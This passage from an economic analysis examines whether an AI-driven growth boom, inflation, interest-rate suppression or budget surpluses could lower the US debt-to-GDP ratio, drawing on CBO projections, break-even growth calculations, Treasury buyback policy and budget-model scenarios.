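Military spending fell from more than a third of GDP in 1945 to less than a twentieth three years later, which made room for the large early surpluses. The 2026 budget has no comparable spending to cut. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts defence at 2.8 percent of GDP and the primary deficit at 2.6 percent, so eliminating all defence spending would leave a primary surplus of only 0.2 percent.

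Spending is growing on pensions, health care and interest. Social Security, the public pension system, will rise from 5.3 percent of GDP in 2027 to 5.9 percent in 2036, and Medicare, which insures the elderly, from 3.4 to 4.2 percent, according to CBO figures cited by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. War spending ended with the war, but these programmes grow as the population ages, and Congress would have to vote to cut them.

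CBO still projects a slightly smaller primary deficit in 2036, at 2.1 percent of GDP. That is mainly because it expects discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, to fall from 5.9 percent of GDP in 2026 to 4.8 percent in 2036. Such spending averaged 7.8 percent over the past 50 years. If it stayed at 5.9 percent, the primary deficit in 2036 would be about 3.2 percent of GDP.

The projection also depended on tariffs. CBO estimated in February that higher tariffs would reduce deficits by $3.0 trillion between 2026 and 2035. The Supreme Court struck down many of them the same month, and by August CBO expected 2026 tariff revenue to fall about $250 billion short (Inland News Today, *Deficit will be $200B more than initially anticipated*, 2026). President Trump has since imposed other tariffs, which may recover part of the loss. CBO also estimated a $409 billion deficit for October,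 the first month of the new fiscal year, which is $95 billion more than a year earlier after adjusting for the timing of payments (Rainey, *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year*, 2026).

The primary surplus averaged 0.9 percent of GDP from 1947 to 1974, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Why History Shows the U.S. Will Not Grow Out of Its Debt* (2023), a little below Acalin and Ball's estimate of 1.1 percent. Matching the 0.9 percent average would require improving the 2026 primary balance by 3.5 percent of GDP, which is about $1.1 trillion a year, or a fifth of federal revenue. If interest and growth rates were equal, as they nearly are in CBO's projection for 2036, a surplus of that size would lower the debt ratio by only about 25 percentage points in 28 years. The ratio fell by 83 points over the same length of time after the war, largely because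 of growth and low real interest rates.

Belgium and Canada ran surpluses of this kind in peacetime, in the 1990s. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget supports a smaller goal, a total deficit of 3 percent of GDP. Interest alone already costs 3.3 percent of GDP, so even that goal would require a small primary surplus. Acalin and Ball, quoted in the Independent Institute's *Can the U.S. Grow Its Way Out of the National Debt?*, think that a large fall in the debt ratio will probably require surpluses and that surpluses look unlikely.

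### How much inflation could remove

There are fewer old, low-rate bonds for surprise inflation to erode today than there were after the war. In Acalin and Ball's data, the average age of the debt in 2022 was about half its 1951 level, so more lenders can ask for a higher rate soon after prices start to rise.

CBO's estimates of the cost of higher interest rates can be used to work out how quickly that would happen. If rates average 1.5 percentage points above its projections through 2036, deficits grow by $6 trillion and the debt ratio reaches 133 percent instead of 120, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). Suppose inflation is also 1.5 points higher for those ten years, and the primary deficit keeps its share of GDP. The extra inflation makes GDP in dollars about 16 percent larger by 2036. If interest rates didn't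 change, the debt ratio would end near 105 percent, 15 points lower than CBO projects. If they were 1.5 points higher, it would end near 116 percent. Higher rates would therefore give lenders back about 11 of the 15 points within the decade, even though every bond sold before the inflation would keep its old rate.

A bigger, faster inflation surprise would remove more of the debt. In *Inflating Away the Public Debt?*, Hilscher, Raviv and Reis (2014) estimate how likely such a surprise is. They combine data on how much debt private investors hold at each maturity with the prices of inflation options, contracts that pay out if inflation passes a set level. They use these prices to infer how much weight investors put on different paths of inflation. The result is a range of possible losses to lenders, each with a probability. They conclude that inflation is unlikely to reduce the US debt burden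 much, because private investors hold mostly short-term debt and, judging by the option prices, put little weight on lasting high inflation. The reduction can be large if the government also uses financial repression to make lenders wait longer for their money, which gives inflation more time to erode the debt's value.

Option prices reflect investors' expectations, which can be badly wrong. US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent between 2020 and 2023, while the Federal Reserve's 2 percent target implied a rise of about 6 percent. If none of the debt had been refinanced or indexed to inflation, a surprise of that size would have reduced a debt equal to GDP by about ten percentage points of GDP. Some of it was, so the actual reduction was probably smaller.

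New borrowing offset most of the recent inflation's effect on the U.S. debt ratio, much as it did in France after the war. Debt was 97 percent of GDP at the end of 2022, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, and CBO puts it at 99 percent in 2025. Interest payments were $352 billion in 2021, and CBO projected more than $1 trillion for 2026, partly because the debt was larger and partly because the government was refinancing at higher interest rates.

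Governments could in principle prepare for inflation by selling more long-term bonds while lenders still expect stable prices. The US Treasury seems to be moving the other way. In November 2026 it said it expected to keep auction sizes unchanged for "several quarters", dropping the words "at least" from its earlier guidance. Analysts cited in 央广网's *为削减长债标售铺路？* (2026), a report on the site of China's national radio, read this as preparation for selling fewer 20- and 30-year bonds and more two- to seven-year debt. That may save interest now, but future inflation would then erode less of the debt.

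### Can the government still hold interest rates down?

The Federal Reserve has the power to repeat the peg because it can create as much money as it needs to buy bonds. Since 2008 it has bought them on a huge scale to lower long-term yields. Japan's central bank went further by setting a target for long-term yields, and it ended up with 46 percent of net government debt, according to a Fortune commentary (2026). The commentary calls the policy a failure because the money supply grew too slowly to lift the economy or inflation. The lack of inflation is an important weakness for a government trying to shrink its debt.

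Bond purchases also save the government less than they did in the 1940s. The Federal Reserve pays for bonds with reserves, the deposits that banks keep with it. Reserves earned nothing then, but the Federal Reserve has paid interest on them since 2008. When it buys a 30-year bond, the government as a whole therefore swaps a fixed interest rate for one that moves with monetary policy. If the Federal Reserve later raises rates to fight inflation, its interest costs rise at once and it has less profit to send to the Treasury. To save the government as much as in the 1940s, it would also have to keep short-term rates below inflation.

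The Federal Reserve's leaders don't want to peg interest rates on government debt again. Chairman Kevin Warsh has argued against sustained bond purchases and wants to shrink the central bank's holdings, Rebecca Patterson writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What the Treasury’s Buyback Surprise Says About the Bond Market*. She thinks purchases are the most effective direct tool but expects them only as a one-off response to a market breakdown, like the Bank of England's in 2022. Inflation has been above target for more than five years, and the Federal Reserve has started to raise rates. A president and Congress could still choose different officials or change the law, so the Federal Reserve's independence makes a new peg harder but not impossible.

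Savers also have more alternatives to government debt than they did after the war. Americans can now buy gold and foreign assets freely, and foreign investors hold a large part of the debt. George Saravelos, head of currency research at Deutsche Bank, argues that if policy keeps the price of Treasuries from falling, the dollar must fall instead, because foreign owners care about the value in their own currency. A weaker dollar raises import prices, which adds to inflation. Ma (2026), in *The Treasury's recent moves in the bond and currency markets*, reports that gold and bitcoin surged after the Treasury expanded its bond buybacks in August.

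Bank rules are a less obvious source of demand for government debt. Under international standards, banks generally need no capital against the risk of default on their own government's bonds, and they can count those bonds in full toward the liquid assets they must hold. Regulators defend this as a way to keep banks safe, just as they once defended the ceilings on deposit rates. But American banks can meet the liquidity rule with reserves or short-term bills that pay market rates. Since the rules don't force banks to accept a loss, real repression would require much tighter rules.

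Even a successful policy of holding down interest rates would have to work against large deficits. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's figures imply that each percentage point on interest rates changes the debt by about $4 trillion by 2036. Holding rates one point below CBO's February projection for the whole decade would leave the debt ratio near 112 percent, still higher than in 1946. In October 2026 rates were about a point above that projection, so the government would have to lower them by two points to get there. By comparison, Acalin and Ball's correction for 1947 alone is 13 points.

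### The 2026 buybacks

On August 19, 2026, the Treasury said it would increase its purchases of older long-term bonds from a maximum of $2 billion per operation to at least $4 billion. The 30-year yield had reached a 19-year high of 5.34 percent the day before and fell as low as 5.187 percent after the announcement, according to The Standard's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent doubles US long bond buybacks*.

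In a buyback, the Treasury buys bonds from investors at the market price before they are due. It can't create money, so it must pay from its cash balance or by selling short-term debt. Phillips (2026), in *Treasury buyback fails to shock and awe the bond market*, notes that both sources have limits, and that more short-term debt tends to push short-term rates up. When the Treasury raised the maximum buyback to $6 billion on September 9, yields rose because traders had hoped for more. In October, a sell-off pushed long-term yields to their highest since 2002.

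Saravelos uses the term "soft-form financial repression" for both the buybacks and Japan's borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Japan wanted dollars to support the yen, and it borrowed them against its Treasuries rather than selling the bonds. He says American officials encouraged this, and he believes both steps aim to contain long-term yields.

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Increased Sizes of Nominal Long-End Liquidity Support Buybacks* (2026) gives another reason for the buybacks, which is to improve liquidity so that investors can trade older bonds easily. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted investors to focus on fundamentals instead of trading on headlines in a thin August market.

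The timing casts doubt on the official explanation. Patterson points out that the Treasury overrode its buyback schedule only two weeks after publishing it, and thinks the level of yields and the speed of their rise almost certainly played a part. The liquidity benefit also looks tiny. The study *Buyback Program* finds that when the Treasury lists a bond for purchase, the gap between buying and selling prices narrows by 0.003 percentage points, and that the effect fades after the auction.

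But wanting lower yields doesn't by itself make a policy repressive. Bondholders are free to sell to the Treasury, sell to someone else or keep their bonds, and an auction sets the price. The purchases are also small. The U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) lists seven purchases of long-term bonds between September 9 and November 4. At $6 billion each, they total $42 billion, or 0.13 percent of the debt held by the public. The government borrowed almost ten times as much in October alone.

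Saravelos may well be right about the motive, but so far the buybacks have little in common with the unlimited purchases behind the peg. In November the Treasury announced that it would keep the $6 billion limit and leave sales of new long-term bonds unchanged. Ashok Bhatia of the investment firm Neuberger Berman welcomed the decision because some investors had feared that the Treasury would cut supply to force yields down. The policy would be much closer to the postwar system if the Treasury increased buybacks and sold fewer long-term bonds, and the central bank was willing to buy the rest.

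### Which methods fit an AI boom?

Of the postwar methods, budget surpluses best suit today's debt. Truman's argument that a boom is the time to repay debt would apply, and a government that borrows less leaves more savings for data centres and other private investment. CBO estimates that stopping the debt from growing faster than the economy would make the economy 1.4 percent larger after 30 years, according to *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a release from the Senate Budget Committee's Democrats. But a boom would not produce a surplus by itself. Kent Smetters of the Penn Wharton Budget Model told Pringle (2026), in *Trump plans to grow his way out of $40 trillion debt crisis*, that AI productivity gains would barely change the budget balance because new retirees' benefits rise with productivity.

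An AI boom could push inflation above or below what lenders expected. Building data centres and power plants adds to demand before AI makes much else cheaper to produce, so prices might rise faster at first. Later, cheaper production could bring inflation below expectations, unless the Federal Reserve loosened policy to offset it. Lower inflation than expected would benefit lenders at the government's expense, as it did in the 1980s. If the boom also raised real interest rates, a government with long-term debt would keep paying its old, lower rates for years, while one that had switched to short-term debt would soon pay the new ones.

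Interest-rate caps would conflict with a boom most directly. When companies offer high returns on new investment, investors have more reason to sell government bonds that pay a capped rate. To maintain the cap, the Federal Reserve would have to buy those bonds with new money, adding to already strong demand. The government could avoid that by forcing banks and pension funds to hold the bonds, but this would leave less money for the investments meant to produce the growth. Demand for investment funds may already be pushing interest rates up. In its November 2026 *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury*, the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of private-sector advisers, attributes the higher path of interest rates partly to "stronger economic activity and associated financing needs".

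## How much growth would AI have to deliver?

At today's primary deficit and interest rate, the US economy would have to grow by about 4.5 percent a year after inflation to keep the debt ratio from rising. It grew by about 2 percent in fiscal 2026. People who say growth or AI will solve the debt problem often name a lower growth rate or none at all. Some of them mean that the debt ratio will stabilise, others that it will fall, and the boldest that the government will pay down the debt itself.

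### Who says growth will solve the debt

President Donald Trump said at Davos in January 2026, "Growth is the way we go from high debt to low debt" (Tully 2026, *Trump's own Big Beautiful Bill could add $5.5 trillion to the deficit*). He added that he thought the country would be "paying down debt", which would require a surplus in the whole budget.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent usually aims lower. In a Fox News interview reported by The Western Journal, he told viewers to watch the ratio of debt to GDP and said faster growth would "stabilize our finances". According to Fortune (2025), his goal for the deficit is "something with a three in front of it by 2028", meaning less than 4 percent of GDP. In September 2026 he told an audience at Southern Methodist University, "With 3% growth, we grow our way out of this." Financial News' *Bessent* (2026) quotes him at the same event combining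 3 percent growth with spending restraint, a condition the shorter quote omits.

Elon Musk said on a podcast that AI and robotics are "pretty much the only thing that's going to solve the U.S. debt crisis" (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the 'insanely high'*). He guessed that output would grow faster than the money supply within three years. Prices might then fall and interest rates might drop to zero, making the debt "a smaller problem than it is".

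Joe Davis, chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, is more cautious, arguing that an AI boom could give policymakers time for gradual budget reform (Vanguard, 2025). The Daily Economy's *AI Won't Fix America's Looming Debt Crisis* reports that he sees up to a 50 percent chance that AI will prevent a debt-driven slump. If AI disappoints, his forecasting model shows a real chance of ten-year Treasury yields above 9 percent within five to ten years, according to Excess Returns' *When the Data Argues Back*.

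The economist Tyler Cowen predicted in an interview that AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Tyler Cowen* (2026). He thinks a full point would be enough to solve the debt problem, but he expects inflation to solve it instead, with about six years of roughly 7 percent inflation over the next ten to fifteen years.

### The break-even growth rate

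The debt ratio is steady when growth takes off as much as interest and new borrowing add. Call the primary deficit x, as a share of GDP, and set the yearly change in the debt equation to zero:

(z − i) / (1 + z) = x / d

To keep the debt ratio (d) constant, nominal growth (z) has to exceed the interest rate (i) by roughly the primary deficit (x) divided by the debt ratio. This approximation works because 1 + z is close to 1 at ordinary growth rates. The exact growth rate required is z = (i + x/d) / (1 − x/d).

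In fiscal 2026, the deficit was $1.99 trillion and the average interest rate was 3.53 percent, according to Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%*. Peck (2026), in *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises*, puts net interest at $1.052 trillion. Subtracting interest leaves a primary deficit of about $940 billion, or 2.9 percent of GDP. The debt is 100 percent of GDP.

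| Average interest rate on the debt | Nominal growth needed | Real growth needed, with 2% inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (fiscal 2026) | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| 4.5% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| 5.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Rebecca Patterson does a similar calculation on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. She adds a primary deficit of 2.6 percent to a real interest rate of 1.4 percent and gets a required real growth rate of 4 percent, twice the current rate.

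In fiscal 2026 the ratio rose by less than a percentage point even though real growth was only about 2 percent. Prices rose by about 4 percent, which brought nominal growth to about 6 percent, close to the break-even rate. But lenders have already responded, and ten-year yields are above 5 percent. Ma reports that about a third of publicly held debt falls due within 12 months. As that debt is refinanced, the average interest rate will probably move toward the rate in the second row of the table unless yields come down.

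Phillip Swagel, the director of CBO, gave a higher figure than Patterson's. According to *It's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy can steady U.S. debt* (Ma, 2026), he said that steadying the debt would take growth of 5 to 6 percent and that a strong economy alone was "probably not plausible" as a solution. *Phillip Swagel says 5%-6% growth needed to stabilize debt* (Rhodes, 2026) specifies that he meant real growth. With the current primary deficit, growth in that range would just steady the debt if average interest rates were about 4 to 5 percent.

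Reducing the ratio takes still more growth. At the current interest rate, real growth of 5.6 percent would lower it by one point in the first year. Lowering it by three points, the average yearly fall between 1946 and 1974, would take 7.8 percent. If the primary deficit stayed at 2.9 percent of GDP, the government would still be borrowing every year, so no growth rate would let it pay down debt in dollars. Trump's promise therefore depends on revenue growing much faster than spending.

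The falling prices in Musk's argument would make the problem harder at first. If prices fell by 1 percent a year while the government still paid 3.5 percent on its old bonds, real growth would have to reach 7.7 percent. Britain had this problem in the 1920s, when deflation cancelled the effect of large surpluses. Once the government had refinanced all its debt at zero interest, the required growth rate would drop to about 4 percent. Musk's argument therefore depends on both very fast growth and very cheap borrowing, but fast growth may itself raise real interest rates.

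### Where Wolfers's 6 percent comes from

In *Could the AI Boom Solve America's Debt Problem?* (2026), University of Michigan economist Justin Wolfers estimates that, given the current debt and deficit, the economy would have to grow roughly 6 percent a year after inflation to make the debt sustainable. He adds that economists would be thrilled if AI raised growth from 2 to 3 percent, but that this would not be enough.

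Two calculations give a required growth rate of about 6 percent. The simpler one uses the total deficit, including interest. Wolfers, in *How I learned to stop relaxing and start worrying about the debt*, puts debt at roughly 100 percent of GDP and the deficit at roughly 5.8 percent. Debt then grows by about 6 percent a year, so nominal GDP must also grow by about 6 percent to keep the ratio of debt to GDP from rising. With 2 percent inflation, that takes only about 4 percent real growth.

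The other calculation assumes that the government pays 5 percent, about the current ten-year yield, on all its debt. If the primary deficit stayed at 2.9 percent of GDP, the break-even growth rate would be 6 percent after inflation.

Wolfers refers to the current debt and deficit, which suggests he used the simpler calculation. If so, his 6 percent should not be described as growth after inflation. But it is about right as an estimate of what the government would need once it had refinanced its debt at today's yields. Either way, 3 percent growth is too little if the primary deficit doesn't shrink. At the current interest rate, the ratio would keep rising for decades toward a ceiling of about 195 percent.

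### The case for 3 percent

But the primary deficit would probably shrink, which is the best argument for Bessent's lower number. Faster growth raises incomes and therefore tax revenue, while some spending doesn't grow with the economy.

Reason (2026) estimates that if annual productivity growth rose by one percentage point, about as much as in the technology boom of 1995 to 2005, revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and eventually $834 billion a year higher, or 1.8 percent of GDP. Taking that off today's primary deficit leaves 1.1 percent of GDP and lowers the break-even growth rate from 4.5 to 2.6 percent, so Bessent's 3 percent growth would be enough. But if the average interest rate also rose by one percentage point, the break-even rate would be 3.6 percent, and 3 percent growth would again fall short.

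The extra revenue also takes years to build up, and debt keeps growing in the meantime. Tully projects that with 3 percent real growth, the primary deficit would disappear by 2035, but the country would still owe about $53 trillion, more than its GDP. He considers even this too optimistic because Medicare and Social Security costs would also rise. In a CBO scenario with average real growth of 2.6 percent, debt reaches 109 percent of GDP in 2036 instead of 120 percent, according to Mauldin Economics' *The One Thing We Haven't Talked About*.

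Eliminating the deficit would take much less economic growth if spending were restrained. The Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a research group, calculated in a 2025 study cited by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation that eliminating the deficit by 2035 would take real growth of 4.31 percent a year. If mandatory spending, which includes Social Security and Medicare, grew more slowly by 2 percent a year, growth of 3.06 percent would be enough. That is close to what Bessent described in September. However, the study left out the 2025 tax law, which adds an estimated $4.1 trillion to the debt between 2026 and 2036.

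Growth of 3 percent could plausibly stabilise the debt ratio, though not quickly and at a level above today's, if Congress saved the extra revenue and interest rates didn't rise much. Under current spending plans, the government still could not pay down its debt.

### What forecasters expect from AI

Most forecasts of AI's effect on growth are well below what a steady primary deficit would require. In the Center for American Progress report, Kogan and Bernstein cite a review by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, which found that most economists it covered expect AI to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. People inside the AI industry expect much more, mainly because they are more confident about what AI will be able to do.

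Kogan and Bernstein also cite a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which points to productivity growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 1.8 percent over the past decade. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* reports three higher private forecasts, with expected gains by 2034 of around 10 percent from JPMorgan, 15 percent from Goldman Sachs and 20 percent from PwC. If these refer to the size of the economy, they amount to 1 to 2 percentage points of extra growth a year. In Davis's model, growth is 50 percent above the consensus, which would be about 1 extra percentage point a year.

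| Forecast | Extra growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Most economists in Cunningham's review | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Cowen | 0.5 |
| Survey by Karger and colleagues | About 0.7 |
| Davis | About 1 |
| JPMorgan | About 1 |
| Goldman Sachs | About 1.6 |
| PwC | About 2 |
| Needed with a steady primary deficit | 2.7 |

The last row is 4.5 percent minus CBO's projected growth of 1.8 percent. The forecasts don't all use the same starting point. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* also points out that CBO's projection includes a boost from AI, so some of the extra growth is already in it.

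Wolfers (2026) argues in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that even optimists aren't forecasting the growth the government needs. That is true of everyone in the table, but not of every optimist. Natasha Sarin of the Yale Budget Lab told Patterson on the podcast that very optimistic forecasts by technologists put growth at around 4 percent. Musk has speculated about triple-digit growth, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. If the economy grew 20 percent a year and the average interest rate stayed at 3.5 percent, the debt ratio would halve in about six years.

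Growth has been much slower than that, averaging 2.5 percent a year over the past 30 years, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. Before the pandemic, calendar-year growth last reached 4 percent in 2000. Faster growth is harder to achieve when the workforce grows slowly, because GDP growth is roughly productivity growth plus growth in hours worked. CBO's projections include productivity growth of 1.5 percent and imply growth in hours of about 0.3 percent. With hours growing at that rate, real GDP growth of 4.5 percent would need productivity growth of about 4.2 percent, compared with about 3 percent both in the 1995–2005 boom and in the decades after World War II.

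AI is already lifting GDP through spending on computers, software and data centres, but that is different from making workers more productive. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Pringle that the investment boom would probably last about three to five years. Kogan and Bernstein stress that AI could raise output per hour once, as companies adopt it, without raising its long-run growth rate. A 15 percent gain spread over ten years would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth, but only for those ten years. To stabilise the debt permanently, AI would have to keep raising productivity year after year.

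### Does less debt cause growth?

Smetters thinks supporters of the growth solution have cause and effect backwards. In his view, a government deals with its debt to help the economy grow, since less borrowing leaves more savings for private investment.

That effect is real but seems small. Kogan and Bernstein cite CBO's 2025 estimate that real national income per person would rise by 52 percent by 2055 if the debt ratio were stable, and by 47 percent if it kept rising. The difference is about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. Growth has a much larger effect on debt. The Irish Times cites another 2025 CBO scenario, in which debt would be 113 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 percent if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than in the main projection.

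Smetters's argument that growth would raise government spending is stronger. He argues that new retirees' Social Security benefits would rise because they are based on past wages. He also argues that doctors could earn more from privately insured patients as the economy grew, so Medicare and Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes, would have to pay doctors more to keep them.

CBO's scenarios still show faster growth improving the budget, partly because after a person's first year of retirement, benefits rise only with prices. But according to World Commerce Review's article, much of the projected improvement depends on spending patterns that policymakers haven't followed in the past. If Congress let all spending grow with the economy, the primary deficit would shrink much less, and the growth needed would be closer to 4.5 percent than to 3 percent.

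### Does debt matter if AI succeeds?

Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, thinks a successful AI boom would make the debt unimportant. In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026), he adds one percentage point to CBO's forecast of productivity growth, which makes GDP in 2036 about $4 trillion larger in 2026 dollars. He then compares yearly deficits of $2 trillion and $1 trillion. After ten years, the larger deficits leave the debt $10 trillion higher and yearly interest $350 billion to $400 billion higher. In his scenario, Americans would still be far better off with the boom and the extra debt than with neither.

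The $4 trillion would go to households and companies, but the government would collect part of it as revenue. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget puts federal revenue at 16.7 percent of GDP. At that share, the government would collect about $670 billion of the $4 trillion, more than the extra interest it would have to pay.

Baker's example, however, keeps the deficit near $2 trillion, whereas CBO projects that it will reach $3.1 trillion by 2036 under current law. With 2 percent inflation, GDP and the debt in Baker's boom would each be about $52 trillion in 2036 dollars. The debt would therefore stay at about 100 percent of GDP, but only because the deficit fell from 6.2 to 3.8 percent of GDP.

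He also argues that nobody should worry about the debt if AI is a bubble. A crash could cut demand by 3 to 4 percent of GDP, and the government would have to fight unemployment while the Federal Reserve cut interest rates. That is a good reason not to cut spending during the crash, but a recession would still raise the debt ratio. Wolfers, who opposed spending cuts after the 2008 crisis, argues that a government that wants to act boldly in emergencies has to make room in ordinary times for the extra borrowing.

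Baker's two cases also leave out a moderate success, in which AI adds roughly Cowen's half a percentage point to growth and there is no crash to bring interest rates down. Growth would then be about 2.3 percent, well below the break-even rate, and the debt would keep rising faster than the economy.

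## What do budget models say an AI boom would do?

Most budget models show an AI boom slowing the rise in the US debt ratio but not reversing it. The break-even calculation finds how much growth would offset a fixed primary deficit. Budget models also estimate how faster growth would change tax revenue, government spending and interest rates.

### How faster growth changes the budget

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) follows these effects over 30 years. Elmendorf, one of the economists who partly credited growth for the postwar fall in debt, ran CBO from 2009 to 2015. The paper starts from CBO's projection that debt will reach 175 percent of GDP in 2056. It then adds half a percentage point a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures output relative to the labour and capital that go into it.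 The boost applies only to businesses outside farming, about three quarters of the economy, but it also encourages investment, so GDP still grows about half a point a year faster and is 16 percent higher after 30 years. The boost is in addition to the 0.1 points a year from AI that CBO's projection already includes over the next decade.

If everyone's income rises in proportion, debt reaches 136 percent of GDP in 2056. That is 39 percentage points lower than CBO projects but still far above today's ratio. Lower non-interest spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points, and higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2.

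Revenue contributes so little because it mostly keeps pace with GDP. Tax brackets rise with prices but not with real wages, so growth pushes some people into higher brackets. CBO estimates that this adds only 0.14 percent of GDP to revenue after 30 years.

Spending grows more slowly than GDP because retirees' benefits rise only with prices once they have started, fewer people are poor enough to qualify for Medicaid, and discretionary spending shrinks from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent by 2056. CBO's own approach would reduce discretionary spending to 4.0 percent, which helps explain why its 2025 scenario of faster productivity growth lowered the debt ratio slightly more, by 43 points. The Irish Times reports that the White House economic team believes in that scenario and expects debt to fall, but the scenario still ends with a higher debt ratio than today's.

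The remaining 7 points come from growth and interest on existing debt. Growth makes that debt smaller relative to GDP, but CBO assumes that interest rates rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does, so once the government has refinanced its old bonds, the gap between interest rates and growth is almost the same as before. If interest rates didn't rise, the 2056 ratio would be another 12 points lower. Growth above the interest rate, which people usually credit for the postwar fall in debt, therefore contributes little to the fall in this projection.

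*The silent wager* (Bales 2026), a study for the German development bank KfW, reaches a similar result with a different method. In Bales's projections, the debt ratio rises to 185 percent in 2056 without any boost from AI. It reaches 161 percent if AI adds 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and 139 percent if AI adds 0.4 points. He holds the interest rate at 4.3 percent throughout.

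In Bales's model, much of the improvement comes from taxes. He assumes that each extra percent of GDP brings in 1.53 percent more revenue. Extra growth of 0.4 points would then raise revenue by about 1.2 percent of GDP after 30 years, roughly eight times CBO's figure for a slightly larger boost. He also argues that health spending depends on the number of people covered, not on GDP. CBO assumes that spending per patient eventually rises with income. That assumption looks safer because health costs have historically grown faster than the economy.

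### When income moves from wages to capital

AI may raise profits more than wages, and the US government taxes profits more lightly. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* lists the top federal rates as 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares. Much of the country's capital is also in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which get favourable tax treatment.

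In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, estimated what this would do to revenue. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and workers' share of national income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline. The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers and owners of capital kept their 2026 shares, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). CBO expects a $2.2 trillion deficit in 2030, so even the doubled gain would cover about a fifth of it. The revenue Reason expects from an extra percentage point of productivity growth would also cover about a fifth of the 2036 deficit, which is projected at $4.4 trillion under current policies.

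ITIF, a technology policy think tank, disputes that AI will destroy the tax base. It calculates that workers' share of income would have to drop from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for revenue to fall below its starting level. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. Even after such a drop, a second year of growth would restore the lost revenue. This is a good answer to the fear that revenue will collapse, but the debt ratio depends on revenue relative to GDP, and Iselin and Nunn find that revenue would grow much less than it would with stable income shares.

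Inequality lowers the debt ratio further if the gains include wages. In Dynan and colleagues' second scenario, the half-point boost is the same, but all the new income goes to the richest fifth of households, as a mix of wages and capital income. These households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. The debt ratio in 2056 is therefore 49 points below CBO's projection instead of 39.

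In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, the productivity boost doubles to one percentage point a year, and all the new income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. GDP is 35 percent higher after 30 years, but debt as a share of GDP is again only 49 percentage points lower, because they estimate that the government would collect just 15 percent of this income. If it collected 25.9 percent, debt would be 94 points lower, at about 81 percent of GDP, which is below today's level.

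The 15 percent tax rate is a rough estimate. New investments that earn just enough to cover their cost of funding face a rate of about 10 percent, partly because returns from equipment are taxed lightly. Existing assets and exceptional profits face about 28 percent in combined corporate and capital gains tax. Dynan and colleagues assume that new income is split equally between these two groups, which gives 19 percent, and then subtract four percentage points for tax evasion. If AI companies earned mostly exceptional profits, the rate would be much closer to 28 percent and the debt ratio would fall much further.

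A stock market boom could also bring in revenue while wages lag. In the 1990s, federal revenue rose by 2.2 percent of GDP, mainly because of capital gains taxes, according to Brookings research cited in Bove (2026), *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. The extra revenue was gone within a decade.

### When workers lose their jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale's earlier study, from May 2026, includes the cost of job losses. The Lab's economists assume productivity grows 2.5 percent a year over the next five years, the figure from Karger and colleagues' survey. If displaced workers move gradually into new jobs, debt in 2035 would be 100.3 percent of GDP, about the same as today, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. Without the productivity boost, it would be 118 percent. The 2035 deficit would be 3.7 percent of GDP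 with the boost and 6.2 percent without it.

If many people instead leave the labour force, debt depends partly on how much the government gives them. If it gives each displaced worker $5,500 a year, about what it now spends per unemployed person, debt reaches 108 percent of GDP. If it gives each about $42,000, comparable to federal spending on a retiree, debt reaches 112 percent.

The study's figures imply that debt would rise to about 107 percent of GDP even if the government gave displaced workers nothing. Raising the payment from $5,500 to about $42,000 adds 4 points to the debt ratio, so the first $5,500 should add only about 0.6 points. The other 7 points or so of the increase from 100.3 to 108 percent must come from having fewer people at work, producing less and paying less tax. The figures therefore don't quite support *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo,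 2026), which reports the study as showing that AI can stop the rise in debt only if the government gives up on supporting these workers.

Published accounts of the Yale results also differ. The Center for American Progress shows debt levelling off at about 105 percent of GDP with 2.5 percent productivity growth, not 100.3 percent. Third Way, a centrist think tank, puts the deficit reduction at 1.6 percent of GDP instead of 2.5 percent, and at 0.8 percent after accounting for job losses. Different baselines may explain part of this, because 2.5 percent productivity growth is 0.7 percentage points above the past decade's average but 1 point above CBO's projection. A rough calculation that assumes nine years of extra growth and no change in spending plans or interest rates gives a debt ratio of about 106 percent for the 0.7-point boost and 101 percent for the 1-point boost.

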